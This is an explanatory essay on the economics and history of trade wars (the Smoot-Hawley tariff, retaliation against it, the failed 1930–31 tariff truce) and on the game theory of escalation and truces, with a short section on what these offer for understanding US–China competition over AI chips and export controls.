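# What trade war escalation and de-escalation teach about managing AI competition

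## How trade wars start, spread and stop

In a trade war, countries repeatedly raise trade barriers against each other, usually tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Economists call it retaliation when one government raises a barrier in response to another's. The United States raised its tariffs under the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, and several trading partners retaliated. The United States and China began taxing each other's goods in 2018 and have since agreed to several truces, in which they suspend barriers or stop raising them for a set time without settling the dispute. One truce was in force in December 2026.

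The United States and China now restrict the inputs of each other's artificial intelligence (AI) industries. The United States limits sales to China of the most advanced AI chips. China requires licences for exports of several rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars, weapons and chipmaking, and it dominates their processing. This contest is recent, but tariff wars have a century of history and have been measured extensively, so they may hold lessons for it. The first question is why governments get into tariff wars at all, since in most estimates both sides end up poorer.

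### Why a large country may gain from a tariff

*The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa and Redding, 2026) compares trade to an improvement in production technology, because it raises a country's total income even though some people lose. A tariff is a tax on that technology, and it lowers total income in a country too small to affect world prices.

A large country, one that buys enough of a good to move its price, can gain from a tariff. Suppose US importers pay $100 for a foreign machine and the government adds a $10 duty. Some buyers drop out, and the foreign makers cut their price to $96 to sell the machines left over. American buyers now pay $106, so $6 of the duty on each machine comes from Americans and $4 from the foreign makers. The country loses something on the machines it no longer imports but gains $4 on each one it still does, and if the duty is small enough the gain is larger than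 the loss. Economists call this an improvement in the terms of trade, the price of what a country sells abroad relative to what it buys. The gain depends on pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in the price the importing country pays. Pass-through is 60% here, and at 100% the gain would vanish. Ossa and Redding report that Americans, rather than foreign exporters, bore most of the cost of recent US tariffs.

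John Stuart Mill made the terms-of-trade argument in 1844. Economists generally accepted it by 1953, when Harry Johnson published *Optimum Tariffs and Retaliation*, but Johnson saw continuing confusion over what happens when other countries respond with their own tariffs. His analysis put governments in what game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by raising its tariff whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. When both sides impose tariffs, exporters on both sides cut their prices, so each country's gain from cheaper imports is roughly cancelled by the lower prices its own exporters receive, and both countries lose trade.

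The economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger generalised this in a 1999 article and restated the result in *The Design of Trade Agreements* (2016). Governments that set tariffs independently set them too high, and starting from there, both can gain only if both cut. Each government would welcome cheaper imports and more trade at its chosen tariff, but it does not cut alone because that would worsen its terms of trade. The result holds even if governments favour farmers or steelworkers over national income, so long as each prefers better terms of trade to worse ones when prices at home stay the same. Johnson had already identified one important exception, which is that a country much larger than the other may prefer the tariff war to free trade.

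Estimates of how much a government can gain by raising tariffs alone vary widely. Ossa (2014), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data*, modelled seven economies and 33 industries on 2007 data. A government with no fear of retaliation would choose an average tariff of 62% and gain 1.9% in welfare, while the others lost 0.7%. In a worldwide trade war the average tariff was almost the same, at 63%, but every government lost, by 2.9% on average. More recent work finds much less to gain. On his research page *Tariffs and Retaliation*, the economist Ahmad Lashkaripour puts the best unilateral US tariff at about 19%. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (2026) gives 0 to 10%, depending on the trading partner and its response. Its range is low mostly because the model traces effects through third countries. If the lower figures are right, governments have little economic reason to start a tariff war,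 and political motives must explain more of why they do.

### A tariff game with numbers

Payoffs make the dilemma easier to follow. Suppose countries A and B each choose in every period whether to keep trade open or raise a tariff.

| | B keeps trade open | B raises a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps trade open** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A raises a tariff** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

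If the countries meet only once, A does better with a tariff whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they end with 2 each. But governments meet repeatedly and have no strong outside enforcer, so economists have modelled trade agreements as repeated games since the mid-1980s (Buzard, *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Lobbying*). In the simplest version, the threat is that after any breach both sides will charge high tariffs forever.

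Whether that threat works depends on the discount factor d, the weight a government puts on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. Permanent open trade is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). A breach brings 4 once and 2 in every later period, which is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Open trade is worth at least as much as a breach when d is at least 1/2, so it holds here if each government values a payoff next period at least half as much as the same payoff now.

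In *Sustainable Cooperation in International Trade*, Mei (2020) computed the same threshold for real economies, again using 2007 data. The threshold is the one-period gain from a breach divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each period of punishment. In the example, the gain and the loss are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2. For the United States, Mei's model gave a gain of 2.38% of real income and a loss of 2.38% per period in a global trade war, so the threshold was 0.50. For China, the gain was 1.62%, the loss 2.06% and the threshold 0.44. A government would not need much patience to meet either threshold. Mei also modeled trade wars between pairs of economies and listed eleven with a winner, none of them between the United States and China.

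These results depend on the punishment. When the other countries raised tariffs only against the offender and kept trade open among themselves, the thresholds rose to 0.86 for the United States and 0.85 for China. When they kept their tariffs within the maximum rates agreed by members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the offender was better off even while being punished, in every economy Mei studied, and no amount of patience could save the agreement. Adding political pressure from favoured industries changed this only for India and the South American Mercosur bloc. On these numbers, retaliation that follows WTO rules is too weak to protect them. Harsher retaliation deters better but also spreads the war, because the strongest of these threats is for every country to raise tariffs against every other.

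The speed of the response also matters. Suppose a breach goes unnoticed for k periods, and the offender collects 4 in each of them before the punishment starts. The condition for open trade becomes d^k ≥ 1/2. With k = 1 this is the original case. The government needs a d of about 0.71 when k = 2, 0.84 when k = 4, and 0.92 when k = 8. A slow response therefore makes cheating worthwhile for any government that isn't very patient, even if the eventual punishment is just as severe.

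Legal procedure can delay retaliation just as secrecy can, and an offender gains about as much from a long case as from hiding a violation for the same length of time. Under WTO rules, a country must wait for a ruling before it may retaliate. Mei cites a count of 426 disputes from 1995 to 2010 in which the panel stage took 445 days on average, against a limit of nine months, and only ten panels finished on time.

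Governments can also hide protection. A 10% tax on consumption of a good, combined with a 10% subsidy to its domestic producers, has the same effect as a 10% tariff but does not appear in any customs schedule. In *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information*, Riezman (1990) modelled two countries that cannot see each other's protection. They can agree to watch import volumes, and if either country's imports fall below a set level, both charge high tariffs for a fixed time before returning to low ones. This rule sustains some cooperation, though possibly not free trade. In equilibrium neither side cheats, but tariff wars still break out when imports happen to fall below the threshold by chance. Both governments accept these wars because without them each would gain by cheating. When Riezman replaced import volumes with the terms of trade as the indicator, cooperation collapsed. Cheating by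 one country moves the terms of trade in the opposite direction from cheating by the other, so the rule sometimes punishes a country that could not have cheated. Whether an agreement about hidden conduct holds can therefore depend on which indicator it uses.

The main institutional answer to the dilemma was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty that the WTO later took over. In *GATT-Think*, Bagwell and Staiger (2000) interpret the treaty's two core principles as ways out of the dilemma. Reciprocity means that tariff cuts are mutual. Non-discrimination, or the most-favoured-nation rule, requires countries to charge all treaty partners the same tariff on the same good.

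### Commitment, signals and off-ramps

The assumption that punishment never ends simplifies the mathematics, but real governments fight for a while and then look for a deal. The best theory of why they fail to reach one comes from political scientists who study war. Fighting destroys value, so some settlement should always exist that both sides would prefer to the fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from reaching it, a question that applies equally to tariffs.

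One obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it. In trade, a government may refuse to let a protected industry close in return for another country's promise of open markets, because that country could break the promise at little risk once the factories are gone.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows when this obstacle makes a peaceful bargain impossible. A state that is weak now but expects to be strong soon must offer its rival a good share of the future to keep the peace, but the rival knows the offer will lapse when the balance of power changes. For patient states, bargaining breaks down if the shift in the probability of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, exceeds the share that war would destroy. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If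 the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 60%, the product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2, so the rival fights now. If the chance goes only from 30% to 50%, the product is 0.16 and a peaceful bargain remains possible. The outcome therefore depends on how large and how fast the shift is. An ordinary tariff probably moves bargaining power too slowly to meet the condition, though the loss of a whole strategic industry might meet it.

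Fearon's other obstacle is private information. Leaders know how much pain they will accept but have a reason to exaggerate it, so their claims alone are not very credible. Powell doubts that this can explain long conflicts, since after a few years each side has a fair idea of the other's strength and resolve. By the same reasoning, misjudgment better explains the first rounds of a trade war than its eighth year.

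To convince a rival of its resolve, a government can send a costly signal, meaning an act that would be too costly for a government that was bluffing. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds. The first is tying hands, in which a leader arranges to suffer later for backing down. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. A president who announces a tariff rate and starting date on national television is tying hands, because voters and opponents will notice if the date passes without the tariff. The second is sinking costs, in which a leader pays up front regardless of what happens next, as when a government buys a year's stock of an imported material before threatening the supplier.

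In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though that carries a greater risk of war. Fearon conceded that actual leaders do sometimes bluff, and tariff threats that expire quietly would be an obvious place to look for examples. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two kinds of signal to Fearon's pair and tested all four in experiments. All four improved credibility when the cost was high, but only one did when it was low.

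When a government ties its hands with a public promise, the promise makes its threat believable but also makes retreat politically damaging. An off-ramp is a step that lets the government stop escalating while keeping the political damage bearable. For example, a government can postpone a scheduled tariff increase "to give the talks time" without admitting that the tariff was a mistake.

### What the competition over AI consists of

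Firms and governments compete to build and use frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Producing one takes data, skilled researchers and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and leading Chinese developers include Alibaba and Zhipu. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and firms in Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply equipment and parts. In China, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are building up an alternative. Governments fund, buy and regulate AI, and some, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, offer capital and energy for data centres.

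Tariffs are of little use in AI competition, because taxing a rival's AI products does little to slow its research. The main trade instrument is therefore the export control, a rule that bans or licenses the sale of a good or technology abroad. Export controls suit chips because chips are physical objects and few firms can make the best ones. Model weights are harder to police, since a thief can copy them. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) described three American camps. One wanted to keep chips, large computing clusters and weights within a small group of allies. Another wanted to sell widely before competitors filled the gap. The third wanted to use exports as leverage, meaning harm that one side can do to the other, or withhold in return for a concession. The first and third aims conflict, because a government that wants to preserve a technical lead will not want to bargain away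 its controls. The second camp mainly worried about substitution, in which customers replace a supplier that has cut them off or might do so. Winter-Levy's example was American restrictions on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's obstacles, especially the commitment problem, to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. Its argument depends on a large and sudden shift in power, which is Powell's condition. A finding from tariff history applies to AI only if the mechanism behind it is also present there. The terms-of-trade gain, for instance, comes from taxing imports, but a government that bans chip sales collects no such tax, and its own firms lose revenue. If a tariff truce held because customs records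 would have exposed a breach within weeks, that finding carries over to a deal on AI training only if inspectors could detect a forbidden training run about as quickly.

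## The Smoot-Hawley tariff and foreign retaliation, 1930–32

The best-known tariff war of the twentieth century began as an attempt to help American farmers. Many had borrowed to expand during the First World War, and crop prices collapsed in 1920–21. In the 1928 election the Republican candidate, Herbert Hoover, promised them higher tariffs. Irwin (2017) points out in *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932* that most farmers could gain little from this. The United States exported half its cotton, a third of its tobacco and a fifth of its wheat, and a tax on imports does little to raise the price of a crop that the country sells abroad.

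Once in office, Hoover asked Congress for higher farm duties and a few other changes. By then, the House committee under Willis Hawley had nearly finished a much broader bill. The committee had heard 1,100 witnesses, almost all of them producers who wanted to keep or raise duties. The bill that passed the House in May 1929 raised 845 rates and cut 82, and it raised duties on manufactures as much as on farm goods.

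In the Senate, William Borah, an Idaho Republican, proposed limiting the tariff revision to farm goods and lost by one vote. That autumn Democrats and Midwestern Republicans combined to cut many industrial duties, often back to their 1922 level, but they had no common plan. In March 1930, with the economy weakening, senators who wanted to protect unrelated products began trading votes, and the coalition broke up. The Senate had set the duty on raw sugar at $1.75 per hundred pounds earlier in the year, but Reed Smoot, who chaired the Finance Committee and came from Utah, a sugar-beet state, now pushed it up to $2.50. Senators also reversed earlier votes on cement and softwood lumber. The final bill passed the Senate by 44 votes to 42, and the five Democrats in favour included senators from states that grew sugar, wool and fruit. Hoover signed it on 17 June 1930. The act raised 890 duties,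 lowered 235 and left 2,170 unchanged.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic explanation of the tariff in 1935. Each producer gained visibly from one duty while the cost was spread thinly over everybody else, and producers kept to an unspoken rule against opposing one another's requests. Irwin objects that manufacturers were not pressing for a new tariff in 1928. He argues that politicians offered one to placate the farm states, and that small and medium-sized manufacturers took what they could get once the tariff schedule was open to revision. *The Political Economy of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* (Eichengreen 1986) identifies the winning coalition as farmers near the borders and small makers of speciality goods, both of whom faced import competition and suffered badly in the downturn. In all three accounts, home producers bargained over the rates with little regard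 for likely foreign retaliation, and Congress was not working out how far a tariff could push down foreign prices, as the large country in economists' models does.

### Warnings from abroad

Irwin counts 59 protests against the tariff from 23 countries by September 1929, and 42 more came later. The working-paper version of *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2021) counts 35 countries and colonies that had protested by that autumn, including Britain, Germany and Japan. The protest letters fill 250 pages and cover some 300 items, from Spanish imitation pearls to Swiss watches. More than 60% of the early protesters argued that the United States already sold them more than it bought from them. The Hoover administration kept the protests private until the Senate passed a resolution demanding them.

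Republican leaders answered foreign protests by calling the tariff "a domestic matter" in which no foreign country had a right to interfere. Irwin remarks that this missed the point, since the protesters were only warning of what they might do. The Congressional Record has twenty pages of debate on the duty on tomatoes and very little on how other countries would respond. Yet eastern Republicans did predict a foreign reaction when it helped their case, opposing an export subsidy for farmers on the ground that foreign governments would cancel it with duties of their own.

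A protest letter is weak evidence that a government will retaliate, because a government with no intention of retaliating can write one as easily as a government that has already drafted its tariff. In Fearon's terms, the letter neither ties the sender's hands nor sinks costs. Mitchener and colleagues list 31 protesters, some of them groups of countries, and only nine of these went on to impose retaliatory tariffs. Cuba retaliated without appearing on the list. Trade statistics would not have helped Congress much either. Among the 40-odd countries Mitchener and colleagues could test, neither dependence on the American market nor a trade deficit with the United States reliably predicted which ones would protest or retaliate. More democratic countries, and countries with an overall trade surplus, were more likely to do so.

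In May 1930, before the final votes in Congress, Canada went beyond protest and raised its duties on 16 American products to the American level. Prime Minister William Lyon Mackenzie King, quoted by the economic historian Anthony O'Brien, called the duties a "practical illustration" of Canada's wish to trade on equal terms and offered to discuss reciprocal trade later. This was a credible threat that also offered a way to de-escalate. But it came very late, after both chambers had passed versions of the bill, and Congress went ahead.

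### The size of the tariff and its effect on imports

The act raised tariffs less than its reputation suggests. Irwin puts the average duty on dutiable goods (those subject to any duty) at about 40% before and 46% after. O'Brien, using a US Tariff Commission comparison based on 1928 imports, gives 38.5% and 41.1%. The previous tariff act, in 1922, had added more than 13 percentage points.

Duties kept rising as a percentage of import prices after 1930 without any further vote. About two-thirds of dutiable imports paid a fixed sum per unit, such as $1.125 on a ton of pig iron, and import prices fell by about half between 1929 and 1932. A fixed duty doubles as a percentage of the price when the price halves. The average duty reached 59% in 1932, and Irwin attributes two-thirds of the increase since 1929 to falling prices.

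Irwin used duty-free goods as a control group to separate the effect of the act from that of the slump. The slump cut demand for all imports, but the new duties applied only to some. Leaving out June, when merchants rushed goods through customs, dutiable imports were 34% lower in the three months after the act than in the three months before, and duty-free imports were 14% lower. The difference suggests that the act cut dutiable imports by about 20% and, since these were a third of the total, all imports by about 7%.

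The method could err in either direction. If merchants had already begun to stock up in April and May, the comparison overstates the fall. But the duty-free goods were mostly raw materials, whose prices fell unusually fast, so the comparison also understates the act's effect. Eichengreen describes a 1933 study by a writer named Hall that used a similar method, corrected for early shipments and several other distortions, and estimated the effect at 3.8% of 1929 imports. A reduction of between 4% and 7% seems a fair estimate, compared with a 41% fall in the volume of imports between the spring of 1930 and the summer of 1932.

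### Canada, Spain and the most-favoured-nation rule

Canada's retaliation mattered most, because Canada bought nearly a fifth of all American exports. The 16 products on which it raised duties in May 1930 made up about 30% of American exports to Canada. They included eggs. Canada raised its egg duty from 3 to 10 cents a dozen, and the United States raised its own from 8 to 10 cents. By 1932 American egg exports to Canada had fallen from about 920,000 dozen a year to under 14,000 dozen. The American duty was meant to limit imports of Canadian eggs, which had been only about 13,000 dozen in 1929.

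The Conservative opposition thought King's response too weak. Its leader, Richard Bennett, promised to use tariffs to "blast a way into markets that have been closed", won the election of July 1930, and pushed through a much wider tariff in September. Irwin cites an estimate that the higher Canadian tariffs cut American exports to Canada by 21%, or about 4% of all American exports. This loss of exports offset about half of the act's reduction in American imports.

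Many other countries had commercial treaties that bound them to the most-favoured-nation rule, so they could not simply charge American goods a higher rate. They found ways round it:

- *Picking the product.* A tariff on cars applied to every country's cars, but in many markets most of the cars were American. Italy more than doubled some of its car duties just after the act.
- *Changing the basis of the duty.* France began taxing cars by weight instead of value, which raised the duty on some models by almost 50% and nearly closed the market to medium-priced American cars.
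- *Equal quotas.* Czechoslovakia proposed to admit 750 cars a year from each favoured country. That was at least as many as France or any other European country sold there and less than a third of American sales.
- *Boycotts.* Swiss groups organised a boycott of American goods over the new duties on watches, and the Royal Italian Auto Club took out advertisements against American cars.

Spain retaliated more directly, withdrawing most-favoured-nation treatment from the United States and raising duties on cars, tyres, sewing machines and razor blades. American car exports to Spain fell by 94% in three years. Britain and its dominions later argued that preferences within the Empire did not breach the most-favoured-nation rule.

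### Measuring the retaliation

These episodes show that some governments wanted to punish the United States, but American exports would have collapsed in the Depression even without retaliation. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to isolate the effect of retaliation. The team collected quarterly data on trade between pairs of countries, covering 99 countries from 1925 to 1938 and 89% of world imports in 1928.

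They used a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining how much two countries trade. In its simplest form, trade grows with the size of the two economies and shrinks with the cost of trading between them. Their version can be written as:

ln(imports of country j from country i in quarter t) = γ × Retaliator + controls + exporter-quarter effect + importer-quarter effect + pair effect

"Retaliator" equals 1 when i is the United States and j has retaliated, and 0 otherwise. The exporter-quarter effect absorbs anything that hurt American sales in every market at once. The importer-quarter effect absorbs anything that made a country such as Canada buy less from everyone, including its own slump and any general rise in its tariffs. The pair effect absorbs lasting features such as distance. So γ measures how much further a retaliator's purchases from the United States fell than these effects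 would predict. One estimate in the working paper is −0.333, which means retaliators bought 28% less from the United States than they otherwise would have (e^−0.333 is about 0.72).

The published article gives a range of 28–32%. Imports from the United States also fell in countries that protested but never announced a reprisal, by 15–23% according to the team's summary for the Cato Institute. Some of this drop was probably less open retaliation. However, the protest variable starts when each country's letter arrived, mostly in mid-1929, so it may also capture other changes in trade with the United States in the year before the act.

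The finding survives several checks, and dropping any one retaliator from the sample changes it little. Its exact size is less certain. When Mitchener and colleagues left out colonies, which did not all set their own trade policy, the estimated fall among retaliators grew to 57–62%. Their list of retaliators also relies on a 1930 survey that included governments still preparing to act, such as Argentina's. I trust the direction and rough scale of the effect more than the narrow published range.

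Their second dataset addresses the possibility that American exports fell because the United States sold many cars, which people everywhere buy less of in a depression. It covers 104 categories of American exports to 59 markets from 1926 to 1932, and the model allows for a worldwide fall in demand for each product. The ten leading American exports to each retaliating country fell by a further 33% relative to other American goods there, and by a further 20% in the countries that only protested. Car exports to retaliators fell by another 46%. Cars made a good target because buyers recognised the brands, and because restricting a consumer good did not deprive local factories of an input. The team calculates that tariffs on the leading American goods would need to rise only about 4 percentage points more than other tariffs to produce an effect of roughly the size found among protesters.

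Countries that retaliated also lost 8–16% of their gains from trade, according to "The Smoot-Hawley Trade War". A country's gains from trade are how much better off it is than if it did not trade at all. Leaving tariff revenue aside, the paper calculates them as 1 − s^(1/4.76), where s is the share of spending that stays at home and 4.76 is its estimate of how strongly trade responds to trade costs. A country that spends 85% at home gains 3.4% of its income from trade. If the share rises to 87%, the gain drops to 2.9%, a loss of half a point of income but about a seventh of the benefit of trading. The change for the United States was tiny, slightly positive in 1930 and slightly negative by 1931. The formula uses the spending shares that actually occurred, so some of the retaliators' loss may come from the slump or from the American tariff itself.

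### The tariff and the Depression

Irwin, like most economic historians, blames the Great Depression on bank failures and a fall of a third in the money supply, which the Federal Reserve did too little to stop. The popular story that Smoot-Hawley caused the Depression, or turned an ordinary recession into one, fits the evidence poorly. Hearings began in January 1929 and the House passed its bill in May, months before the stock market crash, and industrial output was already falling when the act took effect. Dutiable imports were only 1.4% of American GDP in 1929, while real GDP fell by 25% over the next three years. The much larger tariff increase of 1922 came just before a recovery.

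Economists disagree about whether the act's small effect on American output was negative. A tariff moves spending towards home producers, which can raise output when many workers are idle. In Eichengreen's model the act raised American output by 2.6% if nobody retaliated and by 1.6% if other countries matched it. Irwin doubts that this happened in practice, since American exports fell by more than imports, and he cites other economists whose simulations showed a loss of about 2% of GDP. O'Brien calculates an upper limit on the loss from retaliation by assuming that it caused the whole fall in exports between 1929 and 1931. That fall equalled 1.7% of GDP, and if each lost dollar of exports reduced output by two dollars, the loss was 3.4%, or about a fifth of the actual 16.5% decline. Much of the fall in exports had other causes, so retaliation's true share must be well below a fifth.

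Eichengreen thinks the act did more harm indirectly, by drawing gold to the United States when other countries' reserves were already low and by making it harder for debtors to earn dollars. That is plausible, but nobody has measured these effects well.

### Reprisals and the gold standard

The idea that each tariff provoked the next until world trade collapsed is also overstated. Eichengreen points out that European countries made 33 general or substantial tariff revisions between 1925 and 1929, before Smoot-Hawley passed. He considers Spain's tariff a clear reprisal for the act but is less sure about others. Italy had already decided to raise its car duties because Fiat's sales had dropped 30% in three years. Canada's September tariff came from a party that had always favoured protection. Britain's general tariff of 1932 had almost nothing to do with Smoot-Hawley.

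*The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009) attributes most of the barriers to the gold standard instead. Relatively few countries raised tariffs in late 1930 and early 1931. Many more did so after Austria's largest bank failed in 1931 and the panic spread to Germany and then Britain, which left the gold standard in September. Under that system a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, so it could not cut interest rates in a slump without losing gold. Countries that followed Britain off gold could cut rates and let their currencies fall. Those that stayed on it could do neither and faced cheaper competitors, so they restricted imports. The League of Nations counted 23 countries that imposed general tariff increases in the sixteen months after September 1931, and 32 that imposed quotas, licences or similar limits.

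To test this, Eichengreen and Irwin compared the change in each country's average tariff between 1928 and 1935 with how far its currency had fallen against gold. Countries whose currencies held their gold value tended to raise tariffs more, both in a core group of 21 mostly European countries and in a wider group of 40. Britain was one of many exceptions. It left gold but raised tariffs anyway, because the protectionist Conservatives had gained power and the government feared that foreigners would pull their money out of London.

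This argument is compatible with the findings of Mitchener and colleagues. Eichengreen and Irwin explain why a country raised barriers against everyone, while the gravity model uses the importer-quarter effect to remove those general barriers and measures only the extra fall in purchases from the United States. In the working paper, the extra fall among retaliators was about 42% for Canada and Australia but only 19–23% for France, Italy and Switzerland, which stayed on the gold standard. If the gold standard were producing the anti-American effect, one would expect the larger falls in those three countries.

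Other countries retaliated against the tariff, but the retaliation did not escalate much. Canada retaliated twice and most other countries once, and the Hoover administration neither raised duties again in response nor lowered them. The act also weakened the League of Nations' attempt to negotiate a tariff truce. Its longest-lasting harm was probably the system of Empire preferences that Britain and its dominions agreed at Ottawa in 1932. Irwin does not count this system as direct retaliation, but Canada's prime minister defended it as a way to make up for lost American markets. It put American exporters at a disadvantage in two markets that had taken more than a third of their sales, and the United States spent two decades trying to undo it.

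The fairly narrow lesson for a government about to raise a trade barrier is that foreign warnings and declared reprisals are an incomplete guide to the cost. Dozens of countries warned Congress, but the warnings took little effort to send and were easy to dismiss, and Congress could not tell from them which countries would retaliate. Many countries did, including some that never announced it, often by imposing quotas or changing how customs officers assessed cars. Counting only the declared reprisals would have underestimated the cost.

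## The failed tariff truce of 1930–31 and the reciprocal agreements of 1934

While Congress was trading votes on its tariff, European governments met in Geneva under the League of Nations to try to agree not to raise theirs. By March 1931 they had given up. In 1934, Congress allowed the president to cut American duties in deals with one country at a time.

### What the truce promised

In 1929 the League's Assembly called a conference to agree on a tariff truce of two or three years. Governments would not raise trade barriers or add new ones, which would give them time to negotiate cuts. Time magazine credited Britain with the idea and France with advocating it. The conference opened in February 1930, and almost all the participants were European. The United States sent only unofficial observers (U.S. State Department, *Presence of American unofficial observers at Geneva*), and the British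 Dominions stayed away.

The conference did not adopt the truce. The farm-exporting states of Central and Eastern Europe opposed it, as did countries that were protecting their own farmers, according to the League of Nations' *Commercial Policy in the Interwar Period* (1942). One of these was France, which had advocated the truce. On 24 March 1930 eighteen states instead signed a weaker agreement, the Commercial Convention, which ministers and newspapers continued to call the tariff truce.

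The convention treated countries differently according to how they set their duties. Most continental countries fixed many of their duties in treaties with one another, and they promised not to cancel these treaties before 1 April 1931. They could still raise other duties if they gave twenty days' notice where possible and negotiated with any signatory whose trade suffered seriously. Countries that did not bargain over their tariffs made a stricter promise, not to raise protective duties at all. These countries included Britain, which had some of the lowest tariffs in Europe.

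If the talks over a new duty failed, the injured country could leave the convention, but it had to allow two months for the talks and then give a month's notice. Britain would therefore have waited at least three months before answering a new German duty with one of its own. The requirement to give notice of new duties did not cover laws that put duties into force at once, and France and Italy both declared when they signed that their emergency tariff laws fell under this exception. If one country left, any other that thought this upset the balance could leave a month later. The convention included no tariff cuts, but a separate protocol, which the delegates of 23 states adopted, provided for later negotiations on them.

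### Ratification

The signatories had to ratify by 1 November 1930. Those that did would then meet to choose a starting date and, if they thought it necessary, list countries whose participation was indispensable. The convention set no minimum number of ratifications, so a handful of countries could have started the truce among themselves. The convention's first year ran from April 1930, so seven months of it would be over before the ratifiers met.

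In mid-November, the American consul in Geneva reported that nine countries had ratified the convention but that apparently none was willing to put it into effect with the others (Gilbert, 1930, *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*). The League of Nations study counts ten ratifications by November and describes the same reluctance.

The conference extended the deadline to 25 January 1931. Just after it passed, William Graham, the British trade minister, said in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, *Tariff Truce*) that eleven countries had ratified: Britain, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Luxembourg, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland, Romania and Estonia had signed but not ratified.

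Press reports from March give higher figures for ratifications. The New Zealand Herald's *Tariff Truce Plan* (1931) reports 12 of 31 powers, and Time reports 13 of 23 states. One or two late ratifications may explain the difference, but neither 31 nor 23 matches the eighteen signatories. Graham's count of eleven is the safest because Graham names each country. On 19 March the conference passed a resolution that in effect ended the convention, and the conference president told delegates that silence was perhaps the best policy.

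### Why governments held back

Falling farm prices did much to undermine the truce. Before the end of 1929, Germany, France and Italy had increased protection for their farmers. A tariff freeze would have left those duties in place, so it would not have helped countries that depended on grain exports. In August 1930, eight Central and Eastern European governments met in Warsaw and asked for loans and for preferential duties on their cereals. Farm exporters outside Europe objected to the preferences, and the League's November conference reached no decision on them.

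The American tariff had a less direct effect. Opponents had already defeated the original truce when Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley Act in June 1930, although the act was widely expected. The League of Nations study puts more weight on foreign governments' inability to negotiate American duties down. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, two European countries that cut duties on each other's goods usually had to give the same cuts to the United States. If, for example, Belgium lowered its car duty to please France, and American firms made seven in ten of the cars Belgium imported, most of the benefit would go to the United States, which had offered nothing in return.

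Governments were also unwilling to bind themselves first. Poland signed on condition that other countries made no important tariff changes harmful to its exports before the convention took effect. France and Italy, both signatories, raised duties soon after Smoot-Hawley, so that condition was in doubt within months. Britain announced in September 1930 that it would ratify, but according to the newspaper report *Britain's Attitude*, Britain would consider itself no longer bound unless enough others had ratified by April. The ten governments that had ratified by November would not go ahead without Germany, France and the eastern states.

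These causes are hard to rank. Graham told Parliament that he could not explain why Britain's main competitors had failed to ratify. The dispute over farm goods is probably the best explanation for why the eastern states stayed out, and the fear of going first explains why the ratifiers did not start without them. The convention's weak terms may also have mattered, since countries could raise most of their duties after giving notice, which left others little to wait for.

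The study also argues that governments missed a better moment in 1927 and 1928, when tariffs had almost stopped rising and a truce might have been possible among the countries most affected. Nobody can test that claim, but it fits the study's broader finding that governments could cut tariffs only when business was good and, preferably, prices were rising.

Some governments tried to reach an agreement among fewer countries. In September 1930, while states could still ratify the larger convention, Johan Ludwig Mowinckel of Norway invited four other foreign ministers to a château outside Geneva. According to *Le Nord* (1938), they agreed to negotiate a convention applying the same principles at least among themselves. Norway, Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg signed it at Oslo in December. Each promised to notify the others of tariff increases and hear their objections,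 and the group went on consulting through the 1930s. The Netherlands belonged to the group although it had not ratified the larger convention by January.

An attempt to actually cut tariffs went worse. In the Ouchy Convention of July 1932, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg agreed to reduce duties among themselves by 10% immediately and another 10% each year, up to 50%. Any country could join, but Britain did not, and it refused to give up its most-favoured-nation right to benefit from the cuts without making its own. Other countries took the same position, and the convention never came into force.

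### The truce of 1933

In 1933 governments did agree on a nearly worldwide tariff truce, but only for the length of one conference. The League had called the London Monetary and Economic Conference to revive trade and stabilise currencies. Before it opened in June, the United States proposed that no country raise tariffs while it met, and 61 states with nearly 90% of world trade accepted, some with reservations. The truce was much easier to join than the 1930 convention because governments gave up very little, and only for a short time.

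The truce was supposed to lead to a lasting agreement on trade, but that depended on a deal over currencies. The United States had left the gold standard in April and would not promise to hold the dollar steady, because it thought this might endanger its recovery programme. France and the other countries still on gold would not discuss a general tariff agreement until currencies were at least temporarily stabilised. Delegates also disagreed over whether to prolong and tighten the truce. When it became clear that currencies would not be stable, several governments reserved their freedom to use tariffs, quotas and exchange controls. The conference broke up in late July, and most of the statesmen went home and strengthened their countries' trade barriers.

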